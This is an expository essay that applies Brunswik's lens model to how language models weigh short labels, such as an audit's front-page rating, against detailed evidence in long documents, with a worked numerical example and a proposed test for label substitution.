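# Shortcut cues in long documents: a lens-model analysis of how language models weigh labels against evidence

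## The lens model, and labels and evidence in a long document

The lens model is a framework for describing how people judge things they cannot observe directly, and for finding out why their judgments succeed or fail. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed it in the 1940s and 1950s to explain visual perception, and later researchers applied it to medicine, weather forecasting, accounting and the courts. It also suits large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. People now give these models long documents and ask them for a conclusion. Many of these documents contain short labels, such as a rating, a heading or a recorded verdict, beside detailed material from which a reader could work out the conclusion independently. A model's answer can rest on the label, the detail or both, and one answer is rarely enough to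 tell which.

### Judging what nobody can see directly

A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina, so a viewer has to judge size and distance from signs that go with them more or less reliably, such as how high a thing appears in the field of view or which object overlaps which. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who has to judge tomorrow's temperature from today's readings. Tomorrow's temperature is the *criterion*, the true state that the judge is trying to estimate, and today's readings are *cues*. In a document, a cue is anything readable in it or attached to it that may bear on the criterion.

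*Ecological validity* is how strongly a cue is related to the criterion in the environment the cases come from. Brunswik's *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956) expresses it as a correlation and gives preliminary figures that Stanford Seidner, a doctoral student, obtained from magazine photographs. Height in the picture correlated about 0.6 with real distance, the number of things between two points about 0.4, and brightness about 0.2. Seidner used only 12 pictures, so the figures are rough.

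The correlation depends on the environment as much as on the cue. In another of Brunswik's studies, a student was stopped at unplanned moments in her day and asked to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Across 93 such situations, the size of the image on the retina correlated 0.70 with the real size of the object. When Brunswik excluded objects under ten centimetres, which left 59 situations, the correlation fell to 0.14. In the lens model, "ecological validity" always means the validity of a cue, but psychologists have since come to use the term for the realism of an experiment. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) calls this change unfortunate.

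*Cue utilization* is how strongly a cue is related to the judge's answers, and it need not match the cue's validity. Brunswik noted that a judge may neglect a good cue, or rely on a cue far more than its validity justifies, as he suspected people do with many social stereotypes. In a well-adjusted perceiver, he argued, cues should rank in the same order by utilization as by validity. Yang and Thompson (2016), in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, found both kinds of mismatch in the same people. They had 97 nurses and student nurses judge from five cues whether patients were about to deteriorate, and compared each cue's share of the total weight with its share in a statistical model of real outcomes. When the cases were presented on paper, the patient's level of consciousness got a median weight of 0.245, compared with 0.301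 in the outcome model, and temperature got 0.149, compared with 0.052.

*Achievement*, written r_a, is the correlation between the judge's answers and the criterion over a series of cases. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an early example in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. The median clinician's estimates correlated 0.47 with the patients' results on a standard IQ test. Median achievement rose to 0.64 when the clinicians could also read the record of what the patients had said. Achievement can be high even when some answers are far off. Brunswik's student reached about 0.99 in estimating sizes, yet some of her estimates were wrong by a factor of three or four. The largest object in the sample was some 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so errors that large barely lowered the correlation.

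The lens model is named for its diagram, in which lines fan out from the criterion on the left to a column of cues in the middle, then converge on the judgment at the right, like light passing through a convex lens. The lines on the left represent ecological validities, which describe the environment, and those on the right represent utilizations, which describe the judge. An arc over the top represents achievement. The diagram includes both sides because a poor judgment can come from poor cues or from poor use of good ones, and the lens model equation quantifies each.

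Wolf (2003) credits the lens analogy to Fritz Heider, a colleague of Brunswik's whose writings on perception from the 1920s anticipated it, while Brunswik contributed experiment and measurement. In 1955, the year Brunswik died, his former student Kenneth Hammond published the clinicians' study. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes it as the first use of the model outside perception. Hammond, with Carolyn and Jack Hursch, gave the model its equation in 1964, and Ledyard Tucker simplified the equation the same year.

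### A supplier audit

Suppose a manufacturer is deciding whether to keep buying parts from a supplier and has an 80-page audit of the supplier's plant. The front page gives an overall rating of "Satisfactory". In the pages that follow, the auditors report that nine of forty pressure gauges were past their calibration date, a repair promised after the previous audit had not been done, and there were no training records for the night shift. Someone gives the whole document to a language model and asks whether the supplier will fail its next inspection.

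The criterion is whether the supplier fails. The rating is a *label*, a short cue that states or implies a conclusion, status or source. The heading "Minor findings", the word "Closed" beside an old complaint and the name of the auditing firm are also labels. The *evidence* is the passages that would let a reader work out the conclusion without the label, here those about the gauges, the repair and the missing records. Labels and evidence are both cues in Brunswik's sense. Whether a cue is a label or evidence depends on the question. If the manufacturer wanted to know what the auditors had concluded, the rating "Satisfactory" would be excellent evidence.

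The auditors presumably based the rating on their findings, so the two should correlate over many audits, though not necessarily closely. An auditor who walked the factory floor may have noticed things that never reached the report, in which case the rating would hold information that the findings lack. An auditor paid by the supplier may round the rating up. A correlation can't be measured from a single audit, so a lens-model analysis needs an archive of, say, a few hundred audits, each with its rating, its findings, the result of the next inspection and the model's answer.

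An experimenter can also edit the document and measure how the model's answers change. Changing only the rating, from "Satisfactory" to "Unsatisfactory", gives the *label effect*. Rewriting the findings while keeping the rating gives the *evidence effect*.

### Three ideas about substitution

Brunswik would have hesitated to call it a failure when a model answers from the rating and passes over the findings. Cues in natural settings overlap, and he thought a capable judge exploits the overlap by substituting one cue for another, an ability he called *vicarious functioning*. *Vicarious Mediation and Vicarious Functioning* (Adelman, Dhami and Kaufmann, 2025) repeats Hammond's example of pigeons that navigate by the sun but switch to the earth's magnetic field under cloud. Dhami and colleagues give the example of a judge deciding on bail who has no information about a defendant's ties to the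 community and might use age instead, believing that the two are related.

How much a judge can safely ignore depends on the task. Adelman and colleagues point out that if two cues correlate perfectly, a judge can use either one and gains nothing from the other. They also cite work by Gerd Gigerenzer and Elke Kurz in which a rule that used only the best cue matched or beat far more complex strategies under some conditions. When cues overlap little, a judge who uses only one loses accuracy. If the rating and findings agree in every audit in an archive, a model that reads only the rating can give the same answers as one that reads all 80 pages. Telling the two models apart requires audits in which the rating and findings conflict.

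Kahneman and Frederick proposed a different idea, *attribute substitution*, in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002). A person who has to judge something hard to assess instead assesses a related attribute that comes to mind more readily, and reports that. In his Nobel lecture the same year, Kahneman gave the example of someone who is asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year, and in effect answers whether quick break-ups come easily to mind.

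The evidence for it in people is strong. Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a sketch of a graduate student, Tom W., that fitted the stereotype of students in some of the smaller fields. One group of participants ranked nine fields by how much Tom resembled a typical student in them, and another estimated how many students each field had. Resemblance and estimated size had a correlation of −0.65. A third group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. They knew that the sketch was based on personality tests of doubtful validity, so they should have leaned towards the larger fields, but their ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with resemblance.

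The audit makes it easy to replace a hard question, "Will this supplier fail?", with an easier one, "How did the auditors rate it?" Kahneman considered the objection that respondents might simply understand the question differently. He thought this implausible for Tom W., because educated people know that probability and similarity are different things. The objection is stronger here than in his experiments, because a model that receives an audit and a one-line question might quite reasonably take the question as a request for the auditors' view. The idea is also hard to apply to models because attribute substitution is a theory about what comes to mind, and a model can produce the same pattern of answers without having anything that corresponds to that.

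The term *shortcut learning* comes from machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world ones. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys shortcut learning in language models that pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. For instance, if the example sentences that mention cities are all negative, a model may call a new sentence negative because it names a city. Several of the surveyed studies found larger models more prone to this than smaller ones, though those models are now some generations old.

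These ideas are easy to confuse, since a model that repeats the front-page rating could illustrate any of them. Vicarious functioning swaps one cue for another while the question stays the same, and it is often a strength. Attribute substitution swaps the question itself within a single judgment, though the answer may still be right. Shortcut learning concerns how a rule performs in at least two environments. For example, "trust the rating" is a shortcut if it works on honest audits and fails on lenient ones, which no one can know from seeing only honest audits. A narrower notion than any of these is useful for judging how a model uses an audit. *Substitution* means answering from the label in place of the evidence, beyond what the label's validity justifies. Whether the reliance is justified needs a separate test, because a reader who defers to a highly valid rating has done nothing wrong.

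### How a language model reads the audit

Before a model processes a document, software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At 500 words a page, the audit is 40,000 words long, or somewhat over 50,000 tokens. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once, and the leading current models have windows large enough to hold a document of this size.

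As Laubrock (2026) describes in *Represented but misread*, the model has several dozen layers, each of which computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every position in the sequence of tokens. Through *attention*, the state at one position can draw on the states at earlier positions, but not later ones. The model generates its answer from the state at the last position, after the final layer. The audit can therefore affect the answer only through the positions that come after it, where the question is.

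Because information flows only from earlier text to later text, the position of a label matters in a way it would not for a person who can page back and forth. If the rating is on page 1, the states computed for the gauges on page 40 can draw on the word "Satisfactory", but the states for that word can't draw on any of the findings. If the rating is on page 80, the relation reverses. If the question comes before the document, the model can process every page in light of it. The architecture permits these influences, but whether a given model shows them has to be tested. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers gets something closer to a second look, because each new token it writes can draw on the whole audit.

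The rating also takes up only one or two positions, while the findings are scattered over tens of thousands. To base its answer on the findings, a model has to combine and weigh the evidence from the gauges, the repair and the training records.

### What researchers have studied at this length

No published study appears to have applied the whole lens-model analysis, measuring both cue validities and cue utilizations, to a collection of 80-page documents. Parts of the analysis have been done separately, mostly on much shorter inputs. Laubrock applied the lens model to language models as judges, mainly of whether a human or an AI had written a German text. His German texts were chat messages cut to their first 25 words, segments of newspaper articles, and summaries of textbook chapters. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) reports a benchmark of 500 constructed scenarios that measures whether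 a model can identify a cue separately from how far the cue moves its judgment, and finds that the two can diverge.

The work of Song and colleagues is closer to the audit. They mention research in which models could sometimes predict the answer from a document's opening segment alone, and they list summaries of long inputs among the tasks where models tend to give superficial answers. Neither point establishes how much weight a model gives the opening when forty later pages contradict it.

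Research on human judges has a similar gap. Dhami and Mumpower note that the most widely used version of the lens model omits the environment and describes only how judges weight their cues, often because the true outcome is unavailable. An experiment that swaps a label and records the change in a model's answers also measures only utilization. Without inspection results to compare with the ratings, it cannot show whether the model relied on the label too much. In a 25-word message, all the cues are within a few words of each other, so results on such texts provide little evidence about whether a model will find and combine three findings that are thirty pages apart.

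## The lens model equation, worked through for one label and one body of evidence

Achievement is a single number, and a low one can have several causes. The next inspection may turn on things that no audit records. The judge may give the cues the wrong weights, or apply the right weights erratically. The lens model equation, in the form Ledyard Tucker gave it in 1964, separates these causes:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

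The equation's terms come from two linear regressions on the same cases and cues, one predicting the criterion and the other predicting the judge's answers. Each regression assigns a weight to every cue and gives every case a prediction and a *residual*, which is the actual value minus the prediction.

### What each term measures

R_e, the *predictability* of the criterion, is the correlation between the criterion and its linear prediction from the cues. It describes only the environment. If R_e is 0.74 for an archive of audits, a judge who uses only those cues and combines them linearly can't achieve a correlation above 0.74 with the criterion.

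R_s is the *consistency* of the judge: the correlation between the judge's answers and the linear prediction of those answers. Despite the name, a judge can have a low R_s without changing its answers to the same case, though people with a low R_s often do change theirs. A language model that gave exactly the same answer every time it received the same audit could still have an R_s well below 1, because its answers might depend on phrasing, page order or some interaction between cues that a linear formula misses.

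G, the *matching index*, is the correlation between the two predictions. A judge who weights the cues in the right proportions has a G of 1, even if the judge is erratic and the criterion is barely predictable. G is calculated from the predictions rather than the weights, and the audit example will show how much difference that can make.

C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, explain that it may differ from zero because the analyst has left out a variable or because the cues work nonlinearly. For example, an auditor might mention on page 52 that the plant manager has resigned, and the analyst might not code that remark as a cue. If the remark points to trouble and the language model uses it, the model's answers will be right in a way that neither regression explains, and C will be positive.

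The equation is an identity, so it holds for any judge, even one that doesn't combine cues the way a regression does. When the criterion and the answers are each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, their correlation equals their covariance. Regression on the cues splits each into a prediction and a residual. Least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with both predictions, so the correlation is the covariance of the two predictions plus the covariance of the two residuals. The predictions have standard deviations of R_e and R_s and correlate at G, so their covariance is G·R_e·R_s, the first term of the equation. The residuals have standard deviations of √(1−R_e²) and √(1−R_s²) and correlate at C, so their covariance is C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²), the second term.

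### Three archives of audits

To put numbers into the equation, we reduce each audit to two cues. The front-page rating is the label, and a score for how serious the findings are represents the evidence. The criterion is the number of faults at the next inspection, since a count is easier to handle here than a pass or fail. We scale every variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with higher values meaning worse.

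In this invented example, the correct weights for predicting faults are 0.2 for the rating and 0.6 for the findings, and C is 0. The weight of 0.6 means that, among suppliers with the same rating, those whose findings are one standard deviation more serious have on average 0.6 standard deviations more faults. The language model's weights are 0.7 for the rating and 0.1 for the findings. It gives the rating seven times the weight of the findings, although the findings should get three times the weight of the rating.

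The remaining quantity is r, the correlation between the rating and the findings. The variance of the predicted criterion is 0.2² + 0.6² + 2(0.2)(0.6)r, or 0.40 + 0.24r, and R_e is its square root. The same steps give a variance of 0.50 + 0.14r for the language model's predicted answers, and R_s is its square root. The covariance of the two predictions is (0.2)(0.7) + (0.6)(0.1) + r[(0.2)(0.1) + (0.6)(0.7)], or 0.20 + 0.44r. Dividing this covariance by R_e·R_s gives G.

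If the rating and findings correlate at 0.6, the two variances are 0.544 and 0.584 and the covariance is 0.464. R_e is therefore 0.74, R_s is 0.76 and G is 0.82. Achievement is the product of the three, 0.46. The table adds two archives that have the same weights and differ only in the correlation between rating and findings.

| | r = 0.6 | r = 0 | r = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of the rating | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.16 |
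| Validity of the findings | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| R_e | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| R_s | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| G | 0.82 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| r_a | 0.46 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| G·R_e | 0.61 | 0.28 | −0.10 |

An analyst who had only the first archive and looked only at G would probably conclude that the language model weighs audits about right. But the model favors the rating over the findings even more heavily than it should favor the findings over the rating. G hides this because the cues overlap. When two cues correlate at 0.6, any two weighted sums of them with positive weights must correlate at 0.6 or more. A judge who used only the rating would have a G of 0.76. If the rating and findings correlated at 0.9, the language model's G would be 0.96.

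The mistake shows when the rating and the findings are no longer positively correlated. G drops to 0.45 when the two cues are uncorrelated and turns negative when they tend to disagree, although the language model treats every audit exactly as before. A correlation of −0.6 would be odd in a real archive. It might arise if auditors were most lenient towards the plants where they found most wrong, or if someone had selected audits because the rating and findings clashed. An experimenter can also deliberately break the link between the cues by editing the documents.

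The table also shows that a cue's validity differs from its correct weight. In the first archive, the rating has a validity of 0.56 but a correct weight of only 0.2, because most of its correlation with faults arises from the fact that bad ratings usually accompany bad findings. Someone who can see only the rating should therefore rely on it, but someone who also has the findings should mostly set it aside.

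The figures for achievement assume that the total variance of the criterion and of the answers stays at 1, so noise makes up a larger share of both as the overlap shrinks. If the amount of noise instead stays where it was in the first archive, achievement is 0.23 with uncorrelated cues and −0.08 with a correlation of −0.6. G is the same under both assumptions because its calculation does not include noise.

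### Replacing a judge with a formula

The last row of the table, G·R_e, is the achievement the language model would have if its R_s were 1. One could reach it by estimating the model's weights from a few hundred of its answers, then using the resulting formula in place of the model. Psychologists call this *bootstrapping*, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name. Bootstrapping raises achievement from 0.46 to 0.61 in the first archive.

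The formula does better than the language model it copies because it leaves out the part of the model's answers that the cues do not explain. Since C is 0, that part does not help predict the correct answer. The formula has no knowledge that the language model lacks, and it keeps the same lopsided weights. Correct weights would raise achievement further, to 0.74, the level of the best linear judge. The language model falls 0.27 short of that level, about half because of inconsistency and half because of bad weights.

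Applying a policy more consistently helps only if the policy tends toward correct judgments. In the archive where rating and findings conflict, bootstrapping takes achievement from −0.06 to −0.10, because the formula applies a harmful policy more consistently. Bootstrapping also discards any useful information the judge draws on beyond the coded cues. If C were 0.3 in the first archive, the language model would achieve 0.59 on its own, and the formula would add almost nothing. If C were above about 0.33, the formula would do worse than the language model.

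In practice, the formula saves little work on long documents, because someone must do most of the reading to score the severity of each new audit's findings.

### What human judges achieve

Karelaia and Hogarth collected 78 works from 1954 to 2006 that reported the equation's terms for human judges. These covered 259 task environments, with an average of 19 judges per environment and 88 judgments per judge, and almost 320,000 judgments in all. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249 environments. Mean achievement was 0.55. Mean G was 0.81, R_e 0.79 and R_s 0.80, while C averaged only 0.05. Well over half of the environments had only two or three cues, and in most of them the experimenter gave the judges the cue values, so the tasks were very different from reading an 80-page audit.

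The human average for G is almost the same as the language model's 0.82 in the first archive, but that does not mean people's weights are equally bad. About half of the environments whose cue overlap Karelaia and Hogarth could classify had uncorrelated cues, and mean G in those was 0.89. With two uncorrelated cues, a G that high rules out anything like reversed weights. It does not rule them out when cues overlap, as they did in every field study whose overlap could be classified. Mean G in field studies was 0.74.

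Karelaia and Hogarth found that people's matching was slightly lower when cues overlapped more, with a mean G of 0.78 for some overlap and 0.76 for high overlap. This is partly because environments with overlapping cues also tended to have more cues, and people match worse when there are more than three. The negative relation remained when they controlled for the number of cues, but it was not significant under a second estimation method. The two-cue calculation might suggest that matching should instead rise with overlap, but it holds the judge's weights fixed as overlap changes. People who face different tasks can choose different weights, and overlapping cues may make good weights harder to find. Karelaia and Hogarth also doubt that a linear method captures the effects of overlap well.

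Their comparison of *given* and *achieved* cues is closer to the problem of reading an audit. Judges receive a given cue directly, as with a rating, but have to work out an achieved cue from the material, as with the seriousness of the findings. In environments with more than three cues, mean achievement was 0.62 when judges had to work out the values and 0.46 when the experimenter supplied them. Matching was also higher (0.80 against 0.67), but consistency was lower. These were different tasks in different studies, so extracting the cues may not explain the gap, but the results don't support the idea that people judge better when someone has summarized the material for them.

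Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, used a narrower set of 31 studies and 49 tasks. They left out any study in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task, because managers and doctors seldom find out promptly whether they were right. Mean achievement was 0.39. That exclusion seems to explain most of the gap from 0.55, since achievement was much the same in the environments without learning in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection.

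| | r_a | G | R_e | R_s | G·R_e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karelaia and Hogarth, all environments | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, no learning | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, uncorrected for measurement error | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, corrected | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The rows without learning are the better comparison for a language model that reads a series of audits and is not told the inspection results. Those rows still average over widely varying results. Among the tasks that Kaufmann and colleagues list, forecasts of the next day's maximum temperature correlated 0.96 with the actual temperature. When three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides, their ratings had essentially no correlation with how long the patients survived.

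The last row of the table corrects for measurement error. Unreliable measurement weakens a correlation, so the usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. An observed correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.47 if the judges' reliability is 0.73 and the criterion is free of error. Kaufmann and colleagues used 0.73 for doctors whose studies reported no reliability. For judges in education and psychology they assumed 0.90. This was cautious, because the average for professionals was 0.78 and a lower reliability would have meant a larger correction. They treated objective criteria, such as months of survival, as free of error.

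The correction is reasonable for the criterion, since a judge should not lose credit because an IQ test is noisy. It is harder to defend for the judge, whose reliability is how well their judgments agree with their own judgments of the same cases on another occasion. That consistency is a large part of what R_s is supposed to measure, so correcting for it describes a steadier judge than the one who took part. With a language model, an analyst has less need to assume a reliability figure, because they can submit the same document twenty times and measure how much the answers vary.

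The choice also affects the estimated benefit of bootstrapping. Kaufmann and colleagues put it at 0.07 before correction and 0.23 after, but 0.23 is the corrected G·R_e of 0.62 minus the *uncorrected* achievement of 0.39. Subtracting the corrected achievement of 0.45 instead gives a benefit of 0.17.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, examined bootstrapping directly in 35 studies with 52 tasks. The average gain was again 0.07, and they report that the formulas were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the tasks. For the ten clinicians who estimated IQ from Rorschach scores in Hammond's early example, the gain was 0.05. For a different group of clinicians with a similar task, the formulas did worse than the clinicians by 0.14 to 0.17. For the temperature forecasters, the formulas made no difference. Before correction for measurement error, novices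 gained 0.12 on average and experts 0.03, which would make sense if experts know things that a linear formula omits. After the correction, however, experts gained slightly more than novices.

These gains are probably somewhat too high, because they are calculated from the terms of the equation, with weights fitted to the same judgments the formula then replaces. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that only new cases provide a real test, and Kaufmann and Wittmann acknowledge that linear formulas can overfit. Even modest overfitting could account for much of a gain of 0.07.

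Practice improved judgments more than replacing the judges with a formula did. When judges could learn over repeated trials, their achievement rose by an average of 0.18 from the first block to the last. Karelaia and Hogarth found that judges improved more when they were told how the cues relate to the criterion, but found no evidence that it helped to tell them the right answer after each case or to describe their own weights back to them. The human data don't show whether language models are similar, but if they are, telling a model how well past ratings predicted inspections should help more than telling it that it relies too heavily on ratings.

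### Lenses without fixed weights

The equation gives each judge one set of weights. A judge who reads the findings closely in one audit and skips them in the next still gets a single average weight for the findings, so the regression describes judgments better than the process that produces them. Two later versions of the lens model are meant to describe that process.

*Vicarious functioning reconsidered* (Gigerenzer and Kurz, 2001) proposed a "fast and frugal" lens, in which the judge looks up cues one at a time and stops early. It builds on *take-the-best*, a rule for choosing between two options that Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) set out in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*. Suppose the question is whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants. A person who has heard of only one of the cities picks that one. A person who knows both thinks of the cue they consider most valid, perhaps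 whether the city has a football team in the top division. If only one city has a team, the person picks that city and stops searching. Otherwise, they move on to the next most valid cue. The rule never adds cues together, so weaker cues can't override the first one that separates the options, however many there are.

Suppose a judge has to say which of two suppliers will have more faults, and considers the ratings before the findings. If one supplier is rated "Satisfactory" and the other "Unsatisfactory", the judge decides without considering the gauges or the training records. If both are "Satisfactory", the findings decide the answer. A regression over many such pairs would give the findings an intermediate weight, which would be wrong for every pair. An analyst should therefore measure the effect of the evidence separately for pairs with equal ratings and pairs with different ones.

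Take-the-best did at least as well as multiple regression in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's simulations. The audit numbers show how a judge can use only one cue and lose little accuracy, provided it is the right cue. In the first archive, estimates based only on the findings would achieve 0.72, barely less than the 0.74 available from both cues. Estimates based only on the rating would achieve 0.56, which is still better than the language model's 0.46. The model used both cues, but with bad weights and a good deal of noise.

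Picking the right cue seems to be the hard part for people. Karelaia and Hogarth studied environments where each cue deserves more weight than all the weaker ones together, so take-the-best should do well. Mean achievement there was 0.51, compared with 0.66 where all cues deserved equal weight. They infer that a judge needs some expertise to benefit from relying on one or a few cues.

Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, raise a related objection, that the fast-and-frugal lens assumes a judge who already knows which cues are valid. They also cite experiments by Arndt Bröder in which only tight constraints, including a cost for looking up each cue, led more than half of the participants to use take-the-best. Under other conditions, most people weighted the cues and added them up.

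Their own alternative is a *diffusion* lens model. It treats a judgment as a noisy build-up of evidence, and the judge answers when the total reaches one of two thresholds. The average speed of the build-up, called the drift rate, is a baseline plus the product of the displayed cues' validity and the judge's sensitivity to that validity. Time spent on anything other than deciding grows with the number of cues. Sensitivity can change from one trial to the next, so the model can describe someone who starts by guessing and gradually learns how valid the cues are.

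Scholten and colleagues fitted the model to existing data from two experiments with 98 and 160 participants. Each participant made 246 predictions, such as whether a witness was lying, from one to three faces on a screen. Each face was paired with the positive outcome at a fixed rate of 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent. Estimated sensitivity rose with practice, and each extra face added about 150 milliseconds to the part of the response time not spent on the decision. The model fitted well overall, but people were less accurate than it predicted when two strong cues conflicted and a weak one determined the answer.

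Much of this does not carry over easily to language models. The diffusion model relies on response times, and the length of a language model's written reasoning is at best a rough substitute. A language model that reads each audit in a separate conversation also can't become more sensitive over repeated trials. The exception in the fit is more relevant, because a rating that contradicts serious findings is also a conflict between strong cues. If language models have the same difficulty, a formula fitted to ordinary audits, where the rating and findings mostly agree, will overestimate the models' accuracy on audits where the two conflict.

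## When relying on a label is justified

A reader who has all 80 pages of an audit may still have good reason to use its rating, since the auditors may have weighed their findings better than an outsider could. How much weight the rating should get depends on the documents, so an analyst has to measure that weight on the left side of the lens before looking at the model's answers.

### What the label adds

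*Incremental validity* is how much a cue improves prediction when the other cues are already in use. A common measure is the gain in explained variance, where explained variance is the squared correlation between prediction and criterion. In the first archive of audits, the rating correlates 0.56 with later faults and alone explains 31 per cent of their variance. The findings alone explain 52 per cent, and the two cues together explain 54 per cent. The rating adds only about 3 percentage points to the findings, while the findings add 23 to the rating.

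For two standardized cues with correlation r, the gain from using the label equals the square of its correct weight times 1 − r², here 0.2² × 0.64. The gain is the same in the archive where the rating and findings tend to conflict, even though bad ratings there have a slightly negative correlation with faults. The correlation is negative because bad ratings mostly go to suppliers with mild findings. Among suppliers with equally serious findings, a bad rating still points to more faults.

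If the rating were only a noisy summary of the findings, its correlation with faults in the first archive would be 0.6 × 0.72, or 0.43, rather than 0.56. Observations that the auditors left out of the report could explain the gap, but errors in scoring the findings for severity could explain it equally well. If the severity score had a reliability of 0.77, meaning that 77 per cent of its variance reflected real differences in severity, all three correlations could come out exactly as they do even if the rating contained no information beyond the findings. An analyst has to rule out such scoring errors before crediting a label with independent information.

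The right weight for a label also depends on how well the reader understands the findings. If a model's impression of the findings is half noise, it does best by giving the rating a weight of 0.42 and its own impression 0.33, for an achievement of 0.64. With the original weights of 0.2 and 0.6, it would achieve only 0.59. Relying on the label is sensible for that model, and improving its reading would help more than warning it about labels.

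Stopping at the rating is harder to justify. Todd, Fiddick and Krauss say take-the-best suits environments where each cue is much less valid than the one before it, but in the first archive the rating is the less valid cue.

### A test for substitution

A model substitutes the label for the evidence if it meets three conditions:

1. The label's weight relative to the evidence is greater in the model's answers than in the environment. In the first archive, the ratio is 7 to 1 in the answers and 1 to 3 in the environment.
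2. Changing only the label moves the answer.
3. Changing only the evidence moves the answer too little. Findings that are one standard deviation worse should raise the predicted faults by 0.6 standard deviations, but they raise the language model's answer by only 0.1.

The ratios should come from regression weights. Yang and Thompson instead divided the size of each cue's correlation by the total for all the cues, which can mislead when cues overlap. In the first archive, their method gives the rating 44 per cent of the weight in the environment and 59 per cent in the model's answers, so the model seems to overweight the rating only modestly. With regression weights, the shares are 25 and 88 per cent.

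Many models would meet only some of the conditions. Each pair of numbers in the table gives a model's weights for the rating and the findings.

| Model | Excess label weight | Label edit moves the answer | Evidence edit moves it too little | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Substitution |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | No | Yes | No | Justified use of the label |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | Yes | Yes | No | Too much weight on the label, but full use of the evidence |
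| 0.1 and 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes | Too little response to either cue |
| Uses the findings and some uncoded remarks that go with the rating | Yes | No | No | Evidence that the regression mistakes for the label |
| Follows the heading "Minor findings" and little else | Yes | No | Yes | Substitution, but by another label |

A label effect is not a fault by itself, since a model that weighted every cue perfectly would also show one. The absence of a label effect can also be misleading, because long documents often repeat their verdict in a summary, a heading and a closing letter. An experimenter who edits only the front page may leave those three copies in place. The last model in the table would appear indifferent to labels unless the experimenter also changed the headings.

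Experimenters need to know how much an edit changes the evidence. If they change "nine of forty gauges" to "one of forty", someone has to score the edited audit on the same severity scale as the originals. Otherwise they can't tell whether a small change in the model's answer is too small.

The half-noise reader described earlier would meet all three conditions. Judged by what the document offers, it substitutes the label for the evidence, though relying on the label is the best it can do given how poorly it reads. The test detects this pattern, but finding the cause takes further work.

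### Estimating the document side

The criterion should be independent of the label. If the inspectors who count the faults have read the earlier rating, it may sway their counts and make the rating look more valid than it is. Dhami and colleagues mention that researchers without an outcome can use expert judgments as the criterion. When the label is also an expert's judgment, this risks validating one opinion against a similar one.

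A later event is a safer criterion. In *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements*, Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013) drew their cases from the records of 673 emergency admissions and counted a patient as at risk if they later died, needed resuscitation or went into intensive or high-dependency care. Even this criterion is not fully independent of the cues, because doctors presumably decide on intensive care partly from the same vital signs the nurses saw.

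Labels can also change outcomes. A plant rated "Unsatisfactory" may repair its gauges before the next inspection, or lose its contract and drop out of the archive. Either would make the rating look less valid than it was when the auditor gave it.

Coding the evidence is slow. *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (Lehman, DeYoung and colleagues, 2019) describes how 16 hired doctors annotated full reports of randomized trials, averaging about 4,200 words each, for the Evidence Inference dataset. One doctor wrote questions that each named a treatment, a comparator and an outcome. That doctor and a second one independently recorded whether the treatment significantly increased or decreased the outcome or made no significant difference, and marked the passage that supported the answer. A third doctor checked their work. Only 40.5 per cent of the marked passages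 were in the abstract, so coding from abstracts would have missed much of the evidence.

The doctors needed practice to answer consistently with one another. In a pilot, agreement among three of them was only 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After individual feedback, they revised their answers to the same questions and agreement rose to 0.84. On 113 new questions, it was 0.75.

Careless ratings should stay in the archive because the model will be given similar ratings in use. Errors in the criterion, however, are measurement errors and should be corrected. Random ones reduce the validities of the rating and the findings in the same proportion, so the ratio of their correct weights stays the same. But errors that follow the label, as when an inspector copies the old rating, inflate the label's weight.

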